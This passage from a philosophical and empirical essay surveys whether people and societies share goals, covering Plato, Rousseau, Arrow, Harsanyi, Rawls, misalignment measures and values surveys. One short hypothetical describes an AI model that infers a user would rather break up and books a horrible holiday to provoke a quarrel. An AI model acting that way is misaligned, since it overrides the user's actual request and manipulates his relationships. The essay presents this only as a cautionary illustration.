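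The objection is fair, though Tomasello worked on many of the experiments with children and has long argued that humans are special in this respect. The dispute is about whether other apes also share goals, so it offers little support for the view that humans don't.

### What survives

The local version of the claim fails, and four friends who play string quartets at home for pleasure seem to be a clear counterexample. Each wants the four of them to play the piece together, so the cellist, unlike the law partner who hopes a colleague will stay late, cannot get what she wants by leaving her part to the others. The players may disagree about the tempo, but a difference like that supports only the strict version.

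People can share a goal and still have a conflict that matters, so shared goals don't refute the substantial version of the claim, that every relationship contains such conflicts. Ann and Ben both want the house painted, but they still have to bargain over whether to paint it green or purple. Bratman says that one of the main roles of a shared intention is to give people a framework for bargaining, which would be odd if only people without conflicts could share an intention. A couple may share hundreds of goals in a year, from moving house to getting the children to school on time, and still hide money from each other.

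Bratman also limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as a duet, so it excludes orchestras with conductors. Citizens of a large country have never met most of the people they would have to share an intention with, and many go along with the state's plans only because the law requires it.

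## Whether a whole society can have one goal

In the 4th century BC, Greek philosophers were already arguing about how far a city's thousands of citizens, most of whom would never meet, could or should share their aims.

### Plato's city and Aristotle's reply

In Book 5 of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates argue that the greatest good for a city is unity. In the best city, as many people as possible say "mine" and "not mine" about the same things. Socrates compares this city to a body. When someone hurts a finger, the whole person feels the pain, and citizens should likewise feel one another's joys and sorrows.

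His method is to leave people with almost nothing of their own. The guardians, who rule and defend the city, own no houses or land, and they share spouses and children. Nurses bring up the babies, and officials make sure no mother recognises her own child. Each guardian then calls every child born in the right months "my son" or "my daughter".

Socrates lets the guardians keep agent-relative goals. A mother and father who each want "that my child does well" agree because they mean the same child, and he wants to extend this agreement to a whole class. Yet his rulers don't expect the guardians to want what the city needs. To breed better children, the rulers decide who mates with whom, then hide this behind a rigged lottery so that the losers blame their luck. If the guardians shared the city's goals, the rulers could tell them how the pairs were chosen.

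Aristotle argues in *Politics* that Plato's idea of all the citizens saying "mine" is ambiguous. Each of a thousand men might call a boy "my son" as fathers do now, which would be fine but impracticable. Or they might mean only that he belongs to all of them together, and people take much less care of what belongs to everyone. Affection would become as weak as a little sweet wine in a lot of water. Aristotle thinks it far better to be somebody's real cousin than a son in Plato's sense. Selfish business partners have a similar problem, since someone who gets a hundredth of what they produce has little reason to work.

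Aristotle also argues that a city can have too much unity. As it becomes more unified, he says, it turns into a household and then into a single person, much as singers lose a harmony when they all sing the same note. A city needs different kinds of people. His argument shows less than he wanted, because people with different skills can still have the same aim, just as singers on different notes can all want to make the same chord.

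Rorty claims in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* that people are better off living among others whose values and priorities differ. The philosopher Gerald Gaus also saw a drawback. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) explains that a diverse society may notice more ways it could live, but its members disagree about what they are looking for.

Scholars are divided on whether Aristotle treats Plato fairly. *The Politics of Aristotle's Criticism of Plato's Republic* (Müller, 2016) quotes Franz Susemihl and Robert Hicks, who rank the attack among the most successful parts of Aristotle's book, and Julia Annas, who finds it "surprisingly crass and literal-minded". Aristotle remarked that it would help to watch somebody build a city like Plato's. The kibbutzim are a partial test, since members shared property and their children lived apart from them,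 though parents knew which children were theirs. Members neglected the common work much less than Aristotle would have predicted, but most kibbutzim eventually gave up equal sharing.

### Rousseau's general will

Jean-Jacques Rousseau looked for a common aim that people could have alongside their private ones. In *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he distinguishes the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the "will of all", which is just the sum of what people privately want. He writes that the general will remains if we take away the parts of these private wishes that cancel one another.

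The passage is obscure, but one possible reading is as follows. Suppose the best bridge for a village would cost £100,000. A merchant with many carts wants to spend £120,000, and a ferryman who will lose customers wants to spend only £80,000. Their departures from the common interest cancel, leaving £100,000. They would not cancel if several merchants agreed to vote together for the expensive bridge. Rousseau therefore wanted either no factions or as many as possible, of similar size. He even thought that well-informed citizens would decide best if they did not communicate.

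This works only if people have a common interest. If the bridge would enrich one side of the river and ruin the other, we can still average what people want to spend, but spending that amount is not in everyone's interest.

*The will of all*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, treats the general will as a fact about the common interest that most people may not know. On this reading, a society can have a general will that hardly anybody wants, so having one doesn't mean that its members share a goal. Rousseau was still willing to enforce it, and says elsewhere in the book that society may force a person who refuses to obey the general will "to be free".

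### Three villagers and three projects

Another approach is to work out a society's goal from what its members want, for example by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet found a difficulty with this in 1785. Suppose a village can afford one project, and three villagers rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | School | Road | Clinic |
| Owen | Road | Clinic | School |
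| Petra | Clinic | School | Road |

Nadia and Petra prefer the school to the road. Nadia and Owen prefer the road to the clinic. But Owen and Petra prefer the clinic to the school. Each villager's ranking is coherent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whatever the village picks, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

Whoever decides the order of voting can therefore choose the result. If the village votes first between the school and the road, the school wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the road and the clinic, the road wins and then loses to the school.

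The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a method that turns people's rankings into a ranking for the group:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
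- There is nobody whose preferences the group always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second, and other methods fail others. In the method named after Jean-Charles de Borda, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Suppose three villagers rank the school first, the road second and the clinic third, while two others rank the road first, the school second and the clinic third. The school wins by 8 points to 7. If the two road supporters now move the clinic up to second place, the road beats the school by 7 points to 6, although every villager still ranks those two in the same order. This breaks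 the fifth condition, and it gives the road supporters a reason to rank the clinic above the school even if they prefer the school.

Arrow proved that no method works for every possible set of rankings, but a particular society may never have the rankings that cause problems. The political scientist William Riker and his followers therefore went too far when they concluded that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea.

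The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa likes it as hot as possible, Mama as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but would take hot over cold. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so there is no cycle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are "single-peaked". Preferences are single-peaked if the options fall in one common order, such as from cold to hot, and each voter likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then wins.

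Papa and Mama want opposite things, yet the family still has a coherent ranking. For this, the bears only have to agree on what they are arguing about, and there is some evidence that discussion helps real groups do so. But having a coherent ranking doesn't mean they share a goal, since Papa wants his porridge hotter than the warm porridge he gets.

Dividing things is harder, because people who each want a bigger share have no common order of this kind. Suppose Nadia, Owen and Petra vote on how to split £90, and each cares only about their own share. An equal split loses to one that gives Nadia and Owen £45 each. Petra can then propose £65 for Owen, £25 for herself and nothing for Nadia, and Owen will vote for it. Nadia and Petra would then vote to go back to £30 each. A society may well have a stable majority view on how much to spend on defence but not on who should pay for it.

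### Adding up how much people care

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it doesn't measure how much people care. Owen's ranking would be the same whether he hated the school or barely minded it. Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a formula for a society's preferences that takes into account how strongly its members feel. He assumed that each member, and the society as a whole, follows the standard rules for choosing between risky options, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, *W* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … , where *U*<sub>1</sub> is the first member's utility and *a*<sub>1</sub> is its weight.

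Suppose we can measure the three villagers' utilities on a common scale:

| | School | Road | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Owen | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Petra | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| Total if Petra counts double | 26 | 19 | 24 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle has gone. With equal weights, the village should build the road. If Petra counts double, perhaps because she is much poorer than the others, it should build the school. The villagers' preferences don't settle whether she should count double. Harsanyi favoured equal weights, arguing that an impartial judge would imagine having the same chance of being anyone in the society. The argument is attractive, but equal weights are still a moral choice, and someone could reject them without being wrong about what any of the villagers wants. It is also a large assumption that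 10 means the same for Nadia as for Petra.

Differences in belief cause further trouble. Suppose Nadia is sure next year will be wet and Owen is sure it will be dry. They could agree to give her wishes more weight if it is wet and his more weight if it is dry, since each expects to come out ahead. *The self-unalignment problem* describes a related theorem by Critch. Suppose a machine acts for several people, and no change to how it acts would help one of them without hurting another, as each of them judges it. Over time, the machine must tend to favour whoever's beliefs best predict what it observes, which seems unfair to people who are bad at forecasting.

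If we can compare people's utilities, we can add them up, but the total need not be anyone's goal. A village might build a road because that gives the highest total utility, while Petra, who lives there, still wants a clinic instead.

### A decision that nobody wanted

People can run into a similar problem even if they all have the same aim. Three judges may want only to apply the law correctly. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, describe such a court, which must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it, and not otherwise:

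| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant loses if the court goes by its majorities on the contract and the breach, but wins if it goes by what most judges think about liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

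In a second example, three employees who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points. Two of the three therefore accept each reason to buy the guard, but all three vote against buying it. If the company goes by the majority view on each point, it will buy a guard that none of them wants to buy.

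List and Pettit prove that any method, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce inconsistent answers if it treats all members alike, treats all questions alike and has to work whatever the members believe. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives a solution much like the one for the three bears. Majority voting stays consistent if we can line up the members from left to right so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end and all the no votes at the other.

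To keep its aims consistent, a group sometimes has to overrule a majority of its members. Suppose a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. By September it may have to cut other spending or go back on a promise, even if most members dislike both options. A party that does so can have consistent aims for years, but those aims reflect its procedures as much as its members' wishes.

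### Would angels need a government?

James Madison, who helped draft the United States constitution, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, disagreed. Kavka's "angels" have perfect morals but only human powers of reasoning. They may disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means or how a principle applies to a particular case.

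Suppose two people have to decide how to use the last of a village's water. One thinks it should go to the sick today, and the other thinks it should go to the crops that will feed everyone in the winter. Neither wants anything for themselves, and both want to do the right thing, but they would choose different outcomes.

Kavka thinks we can't rely on such people to compromise. Some angels will care more about a particular principle than about reaching agreement, and will settle only on their own terms. They will get their way in disputes with angels who compromise. Others will then copy them, until hardly anybody compromises and disputes never end. A government can impose a settlement and assure each side that the other will keep to it. Kavka thinks voluntary arbitration would fail for the same reason as voluntary compromise. Anybody who enforced the arbitrators' decisions would in effect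 be a government.

Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, reply that a person who overrides everyone else is not an angel. Even real, flawed people already use private arbitration for many disputes, such as those over baseball players' salaries. A government would also give uncompromising angels something new to fight over, since whoever controlled it could impose their principles on the rest.

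The point about control of the government is strong. The point about steamrolling is weaker, because it isn't obviously wicked to refuse to compromise over what you sincerely believe is the killing of an innocent person. But whether people would disagree matters more here than whether they would need a government. Brennan and Freiman mention that truly perfect beings might never make a moral mistake, and so might never disagree, but their argument doesn't depend on this. If Kavka is right about the disagreement, people could be completely unselfish and still not share their goals.

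Angels would also need laws to coordinate what they do when several options are equally good. For instance, they would all have to drive on the same side of the road, and goodwill alone wouldn't be enough to pick one. Lukina's *Angels, Demons, Us* traces this idea from the legal theorist Joseph Raz back to Thomas Aquinas in the 13th century.

### Agreeing on rules instead of goals

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that people need rules about property only because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. If nature gave everyone all they wanted, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, nobody would need such rules. Hume thought that married couples came close to this, since they held everything in common. But British law at the time gave a husband control of most of his wife's property, so the lack of separate ownership is weak evidence of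 what wives wanted. The fact that the Filipino spouses hid money from each other suggests that people can still want property of their own after they marry.

The American philosopher John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions and called them the circumstances of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described a society as having both shared and conflicting interests. People live better together than they would alone, but each prefers a larger share of what they produce together.

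*Political Liberalism* (1993) describes another source of conflict, lasting disagreement about the good among people who reason well and in good faith. Rawls called this "reasonable pluralism." They disagree because the evidence on hard questions is complicated and people with different experiences weigh the same considerations differently. This is also a good explanation of why Kavka's angels would disagree. Rawls thought free societies would always have such disagreement, and that a state could keep everyone to one religion or philosophy only by oppressing people.

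Rawls hoped instead for an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same basic rules for different reasons. A Christian might support religious freedom because God wants sincere belief, and a utilitarian might support it because persecution causes misery. Rawls wanted more than a truce, however. Catholics and Protestants in 16th-century Europe sometimes tolerated each other only because neither side could win. In an overlapping consensus, each side would keep the rule even if it became strong enough to break it.

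Rawls's consensus therefore leaves people free to have very different goals, as long as they pursue them within the rules. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that people disagree about justice just as reasonably as they do about religion. Rawls came to accept part of this objection, allowing that reasonable citizens would favour a range of views about justice. Surveys can measure how much citizens agree on such rules more easily than whether they would still follow them after gaining power.

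The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that Rawls tries to remove conflict from politics. *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that deciding who counts as "reasonable" is itself a political act. Reasoning can't end such conflict, in her view, because people form a "we" partly by contrast with a "they". If the main parties all present their policies as what any sensible person would want, the people who lose out may turn to extremists. Mouffe wants opponents to treat one another as adversaries rather than enemies, fighting each other's ideas but accepting each other's right to defend them.

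Mouffe recognises that the whole society has to agree on this right. Her adversaries are all committed to liberty and equality, though they disagree about what these require. She and Rawls therefore both expect agreement on a few principles and conflict over much else, and her main complaint is that the agreement is never neutral. She seems right about the word "reasonable", which is easy to use against people one dislikes. It is harder to show that conflict is permanent. Danes and Swedes fought each other for centuries and now have little to fight about, although Mouffe could answer that each country has found new quarrels at home.

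### Leaving out detail and assuming something false

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out detail, from idealisation, which assumes something false, for instance that everybody is perfectly rational. Leaving the streets off a metro map is abstraction, while adding a station that nobody had built would be idealisation.

Everyone has to abstract, or leave out details, because nobody can mention everything. A conclusion based on an abstraction can still be true when the details are put back, but one based on a false assumption may fail as soon as anyone relies on it.

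People who talk about a "common good" may be leaving out details or assuming an agreement that doesn't exist. "Everyone in this town is better off with clean water" leaves out who will pay for the pipes and where the reservoir will go, but it stays true when we add these details. "The town wants the reservoir in the valley" assumes that the town has a single ranking of the possible sites. It has no such ranking if the families in the valley would lose their farms and the majority would have to outvote them.

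The common good is therefore an abstraction, and a realistic baseline, if it means a short list of outcomes that nearly everybody has reason to want, such as clean water and the absence of plague. It is an idealisation if it means a single ranking, shared by everyone, of everything a society might do. People easily slip from the first meaning to the second, as when a politician goes from "everybody wants peace" to "everybody wants this treaty".

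An idealisation can be useful to people who remember that it is false. Marschak's theory of teams assumes that everyone wants the same thing, and so can show that colleagues may fail even without a conflict of interest. O'Neill was more worried about theorists who treat an idealisation as a standard that real people fail to meet. Someone who believes that the town has a single will may decide that the farmers are confused or selfish, when they may understand what they are about to lose.

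### One person with several goals

Plato modelled his united city on a single person, although in Book 4 of *The Republic* he divides the soul into parts that can conflict. Miller's claim exempts individuals, but *The self-unalignment problem* challenges this. If a person is a set of parts with different goals, "what this person wants" could mean what the separate parts want, what the process that combines them produces, or what the parts would settle on if that process worked better.

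A person's request to an AI assistant may not cover everything he cares about. A man who asks for help being more productive at work also cares about his friends, his family and sport, and an assistant that took his request literally might try to make him stop caring about them. An assistant that tried to serve every part of him could do just as badly. If he asked for a nice place for a holiday with his partner, it might work out that on reflection he would rather break up, and book somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

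Even Condorcet's cycle can occur inside one head. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats and cares about rent, the journey to work and space:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Flat 3 |
| Journey | Flat 2 | Flat 3 | Flat 1 |
| Space | Flat 3 | Flat 1 | Flat 2 |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on two counts out of three, flat 2 beats flat 3, and flat 3 beats flat 1. She can break this cycle by deciding how much rent an extra room is worth, much as Harsanyi's weights broke the villagers' cycle. But she is entitled to set her own weights, while nobody in the village is entitled to set everyone else's. If she gives up space for a shorter journey, she wrongs nobody and gets the benefit herself, but if the village builds the road, Owen gets the benefit and Petra goes without a clinic.

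This is a good reason to treat individuals differently from groups when judging what is fair, but it doesn't show that each person has one consistent set of goals. A smoker may buy cigarettes every evening and throw the rest away every morning. We could say that she wants to smoke because that is what she ends up doing, but by that standard a village that votes for a road wants the road, and Miller would have to exempt the village as well.

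## How much people's values and aims differ

An example with three imaginary villagers can show that a group may have no coherent goal, but not how often real people want incompatible things. To find that out, researchers need data and a way to measure disagreement.

### The chance that two people's goals conflict

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) adapts a measure that computer scientists had designed for public controversies. It defines a population's misalignment on a matter its members care about, such as what to build on an empty plot of land, as the probability that two different members drawn at random have conflicting goals. The members can be people, AI systems or a mixture.

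Suppose that among 100 townspeople, 50 want a park on the plot, 30 want a car park and 20 want houses, and there is room for only one of these. The chance that two people drawn at random both want the park is about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the car park it is 0.09 and for the houses 0.04. The chance that they disagree is therefore

1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

This calculation allows us to draw the same person twice. Kierans and colleagues exclude those draws, which raises the figure to 0.626, because 6,200 of the 9,900 possible draws of two different people produce a conflict. The correction matters only in small groups. For example, a group of two people who want different things scores 0.5 on the simple formula and 1 on the corrected one.

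In a large population, the highest possible score depends on the number of exclusive goals. It is 1/2 with two goals, 2/3 with three and 9/10 with ten, and it occurs when people are split evenly among the goals. A score of 0.5 is therefore the worst possible with two goals, but not with ten.

The score also depends on how far the goals conflict and how much people care. Each pair of goals gets a conflict value between 0 and 1, which is the chance that they are incompatible. Each person gets a weight between 0 and 1 for how much the matter means to them, and the measure multiplies a pair's conflict by √(*w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub>), where *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> are the two weights. Here is how some changes would affect the score for the plot, using the simple formula:

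| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.62 |
| 90 people want the park, 5 the car park and 5 houses | 0.19 |
| The 20 who wanted houses have no wish about the plot | 0.30 |
| The plot may have room for both the park and the houses (conflict value 0.5) | 0.52 |
| The car park's supporters care a quarter as much as everyone else | 0.41 |

The same people can be well aligned on one matter and badly aligned on another. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a shopper, a retailer and the software that recommends the retailer's products. Their misalignment score is 0.09 for groceries, where the software saves the shopper time, and 0.42 for household goods, where it prompts late-night purchases the shopper regrets. Without the shopper, the score for household goods would be 0.25, because the retailer's goals and the software's are nearly the same. Kierans and colleagues chose the weights and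 conflict values themselves, so these scores illustrate the method and are not findings about shoppers.

Averaging over several matters can hide a conflict over the most important one. Another of their examples covers eight matters that arise when a self-driving car meets a pedestrian, from hitting the pedestrian to running a stop sign. If the car and the pedestrian have completely conflicting goals on all eight, their misalignment score is 0.70 for the collision but only 0.21 overall, because the pedestrian cares little about most of the other seven.

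The weights can also hide a conflict. If a factory owner hardly cares whether a river is clean (0.01) and a family downstream cares as much as possible (1), their conflict score cannot exceed 0.1, even though the owner's indifference is what the family has to worry about.

Agent-relative goals cause a further problem. The measure assumes that two people with the same goal are never in conflict, so Francis I and Charles V score 0 if we record both their goals as "that I hold Milan". We have to record that Francis wanted Francis to hold Milan and Charles wanted Charles to, and then they score 1. Anyone who takes people's goals from a questionnaire could easily make this mistake, because two people who both say that being rich is important to them have given the same answer.

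The measure also leaves out second choices, so we can't use it to learn whether the car park's supporters would be happy with a park. It leaves out who has the power to decide. And it pairs people at random, whereas people choose their friends and spouses and often avoid those who would get in their way.

### A week of ordinary situations

For *Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (2020), Columbus, Molho and colleagues messaged 139 couples in the Netherlands seven times a day, at random times, for a week. Each time, both partners separately described the latest situation they had experienced together and rated it on five-point scales. Two items measured conflict of interest: whether the partners' preferred outcomes conflicted, and whether both could get what they preferred.

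*Vitamin S* (Van Lange and Columbus, 2021) describes two studies in which people reported on situations with others. In the first, only 7.25% of about 6,700 reports fell on the conflict side of the scale. In the second, 284 people reported on situations with any other person, and 9.45% of about 7,200 reports fell on the conflict side. For situations with strangers, the figure was 13%. The paper also mentions a similar pattern in Germany.

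How close people were made little difference to how much their interests conflicted. On the scale from 1 (corresponding interests) to 5 (conflicting interests), the average was 2.10 with romantic partners, 2.13 with friends, 2.24 with colleagues and 2.41 with strangers. The type of relationship explained only about 1% of the variation. The difference may be small because most dealings with strangers are simple, such as buying bread at a marked price.

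The ratings do vary with real conflicts of interest. Participants in the second study also played the Prisoner's Dilemma for money and rated it 3.23 on average, well above their ratings of daily life. Noticing such differences can be useful. *Adaptations to infer fitness interdependence promote the evolution of cooperation* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2023) presents a model in which individuals that detected them often did better than those that always or never cooperated, even though detection carried a penalty.

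These results are evidence against the view that life is a constant struggle. They are weaker evidence that people share goals, because the questions were about whether both people could get what they wanted. A couple would report no conflict if one person read while the other watched football, even though they wanted different things.

Participants reported about 25 situations each with their partner, so even a rate of 7.25% comes to nearly two conflicts per person in a week. Some of these conflicts seem to have mattered. When one partner saw more conflict in a situation, the other tended to report that they had behaved less cooperatively. People who reported more conflict during the week were also less committed to the relationship a week later, even after accounting for their commitment at the start. However, people who are already becoming less committed may notice more conflicts.

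The diaries probably also missed some conflicts. In the 1,781 cases where both partners described the same situation, their conflict ratings correlated at only 0.30. Part of that gap is measurement error, since two questions make a crude scale, but one partner may also see a conflict that the other doesn't. A Filipino wife whose husband was secretly keeping part of his pay would have had no conflict over it to report. A couple who disagree about having a third child could easily get through 49 messages without the subject coming up.

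To test the claim that every relationship contains conflicts that matter, it would be most useful to know what share of couples go a whole year without one. A week is too short, because a couple with no conflict that week may have had a serious one the month before.

### Groups that mostly overlap

People may have few conflicts because they have similar values, or because they avoid subjects they disagree about. Researchers can use surveys to ask people about their values directly.

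Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. They compared groups on 22 variables, including trust, moral attitudes and ten broad values such as power and stimulation. For each pair of groups, they calculated how much the two sets of answers overlapped.

If both sets of answers form bell curves of the same width, the overlap is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Psychologists call a gap of 0.8 large, but it still leaves an overlap of 69%. A medium gap of 0.5 leaves 80%. Americans and Yemenis overlap by 80% in how much they trust science, with Yemenis trusting it more on average.

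Women and men overlapped by 97% on average. Groups that differed in age, income or education overlapped by 96%, religious denominations by about 90% and countries by 84%. But some countries differed greatly on particular subjects. The lowest overlap on whether homosexuality, abortion and similar things can be justified was 6%, between Pakistan on one side and the Netherlands and Sweden on the other.

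The values of two groups can overlap heavily even when individuals disagree. Suppose half of all men and half of all women support the death penalty. The sexes' views overlap completely, but a man and a woman drawn at random will disagree half of the time. Hanel and colleagues' results show that we can usually infer little about someone's values from their sex, income or even country. This is good evidence against the idea that the world is divided into rival blocs, each with its own morality, but it doesn't show how much individuals differ.

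Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. They used three datasets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, competence and close relationships. Only conformity values varied in the way we would expect if each country had a distinct culture that its people shared.

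People agree even more about whether cooperation is good. In 2019 the Oxford researcher Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues published a study of ethnographic records from 60 societies. They looked for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly, because it showed that the thief did not fear the owner.

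But Curry's study covered only whether people thought each kind of behaviour was good. It did not cover what someone should do when helping their family means dividing something unfairly, and societies could differ greatly on that.

### Are countries growing apart?

The psychologist Patricia Greenfield doubted that Fischer and Schwartz would have found such small differences between countries a few decades earlier. Greenfield (2013) argued that cities, schools and the internet make countries more alike while making the people within each country less alike.

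Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, found a different trend. They analyzed answers to 40 World Values Survey questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. On 27 of the 40, the countries' averages moved further apart. Disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend. The survey began in 1981, so Greenfield could still be right about earlier periods, but her account does not fit the last four decades well.

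Countries moved apart most on tolerance. The spread in national attitudes to homosexuality grew by 141%. In Australia, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. The gap grew mainly because rich Western countries became more permissive much faster than the rest of the world. Countries in the same region became more alike, however, and the worldwide divergence has slowed.

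With each round of the survey, countries moved on average only about 0.003 further from the middle of the world's countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over all seven rounds, this added up to less than 2% of the scale.

Two countries' values can also diverge and still overlap heavily. If the gap between the countries doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, their overlap falls only from 92% to 84%. Jackson and Medvedev would count this as a clear divergence, while Hanel and colleagues could still say that the two countries share most of their answers.

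### How different people think their opponents are

People often overestimate how much other groups differ from them, and the way researchers present their results may be partly why. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people charts of two groups and asked how similar the groups were. When the groups overlapped by 80%, people who saw a bar chart of the averages put the similarity at 65% on average, while those who saw two overlapping curves put it at 78%.

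Political opponents misjudge each other more seriously. *The Perception Gap*, a 2019 survey of Americans by the research organisation More in Common, found that Democrats and Republicans each thought about 55% of the other side held extreme views, when the real figure was about 30%. For example, Democrats guessed that around half of Republicans would agree that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, but more than four fifths did.

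The word "properly" makes this statement easy to accept. A Republican who wants to let in 100,000 people a year and a Democrat who wants to let in two million can both agree with it. The survey shows that Democrats were wrong about how Republicans would answer, but not that the two sides would agree on an immigration law.

People can also overestimate how much others agree with them. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought that more than 60% of other students would also agree, while those who refused thought that only about a third would. People seem to exaggerate both how many others are on their side and how extreme the rest are, so their impressions are a poor guide to how much people really disagree.

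### People who rate AI answers

AI companies train chatbots partly on human ratings, so they have a great deal of data on how people disagree about which of several answers to the same request is better. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the people whose ratings it used to train its InstructGPT models agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

This is a score of about 0.27 on Kierans and colleagues' measure. Raters choosing between two answers would get the same score if they always split 84 to 16. OpenAI had chosen these raters partly because they agreed with its own researchers, so a random sample of the public might well have agreed with each other less. But some of the disagreement must come from haste and mistakes. Two raters can want the same thing from a chatbot and still differ because one missed a factual error.

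Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM dataset, released in 2024, to show which people prefer which language model answers. They recorded the backgrounds of 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Which models ranked highest depended partly on which participants the researchers counted. But participants chose their own topics, so one might have rated a model on abortion and another on recipes. Some of the apparent differences in taste could therefore be due to topic.

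A larger dataset from 2025, Community Alignment, contains almost 200,000 comparisons by people in five countries. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues built it after a study of 15,000 people found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. This lack of variety limits what ratings can reveal about people's values. If a woman wants a blunt answer based on her religion and all the answers on offer are polite and secular, her choice will show little about her. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write sets of deliberately varied answers.

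Agreement among raters depends heavily on which answers they are asked to compare. A company could raise it by offering pairs in which one answer is obviously worse, without making the raters' values any more alike.

### From shared values to opposed aims

*Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) divides values into ten types, some of which are hard to pursue together. Someone who wants both excitement and security, for example, will sometimes have to give up one for the other. People who hold all the same values can therefore still disagree about which should come first, and so want different things done.

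Even a small difference in how people rank their values can put them on opposite sides. Suppose a nurse rates safety at 9 out of 10 and privacy at 8, and a shopkeeper rates safety at 8 and privacy at 9. Their survey answers look almost identical. But if the council proposes a camera on every street, trading privacy for safety, the nurse will vote for it and the shopkeeper will vote against it.

People also differ in how they apply a value. Two brothers may both think they should look after their elderly father, but one wants him to move in and the other wants to find him a good nursing home. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* compared the examples that people in different countries gave of particular values. People could usually match examples from another country to the right value, and in most cases the examples varied more within countries than between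 them. This suggests that disagreements about how to apply a value are at least as common within a country as between countries.

Finally, people differ over whose good should come first. Curry's list includes helping one's family, and two families that both follow that rule can each want the same thing for their own children.

The score of Kierans and colleagues can therefore go from one extreme to the other without any change in the population. Suppose we ask 100 parents in a town three questions:

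| Question | Answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Should children get a good education? | All say yes | 0 |
| Should the town spend its spare money on the school or the clinic? | 60 say the school, 40 the clinic | 0.48 |
| Whose child should get the last place at the best school? | Each names their own | 1 |

Value surveys mostly ask questions like whether a good education is important, so they find a lot of agreement. But parents competing for places at a school could become more alike in their values and end up in a worse conflict. If those who care little about schooling came to care as much as the rest, more of them would want the last place.

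Some of the 40 who chose the clinic might change their minds if they knew more about the school. Better information is less likely to settle who gets the last place, because the parents already know what they want. But some parents might give way if another child needed the place much more than their own, and researchers could survey them to find out how much more. The resulting welfare trade-off ratio between one family's child and another's would be a better measure of how far the parents are aligned than their views on education.

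## Whether the differences would survive reflection

Some people who vote for a clinic would vote for a school instead if they knew more about either one. If every disagreement were like that, people who want different things today would want the same things once they had learned and thought enough. A person's or group's extrapolated values are the values they would hold after such learning and thought.

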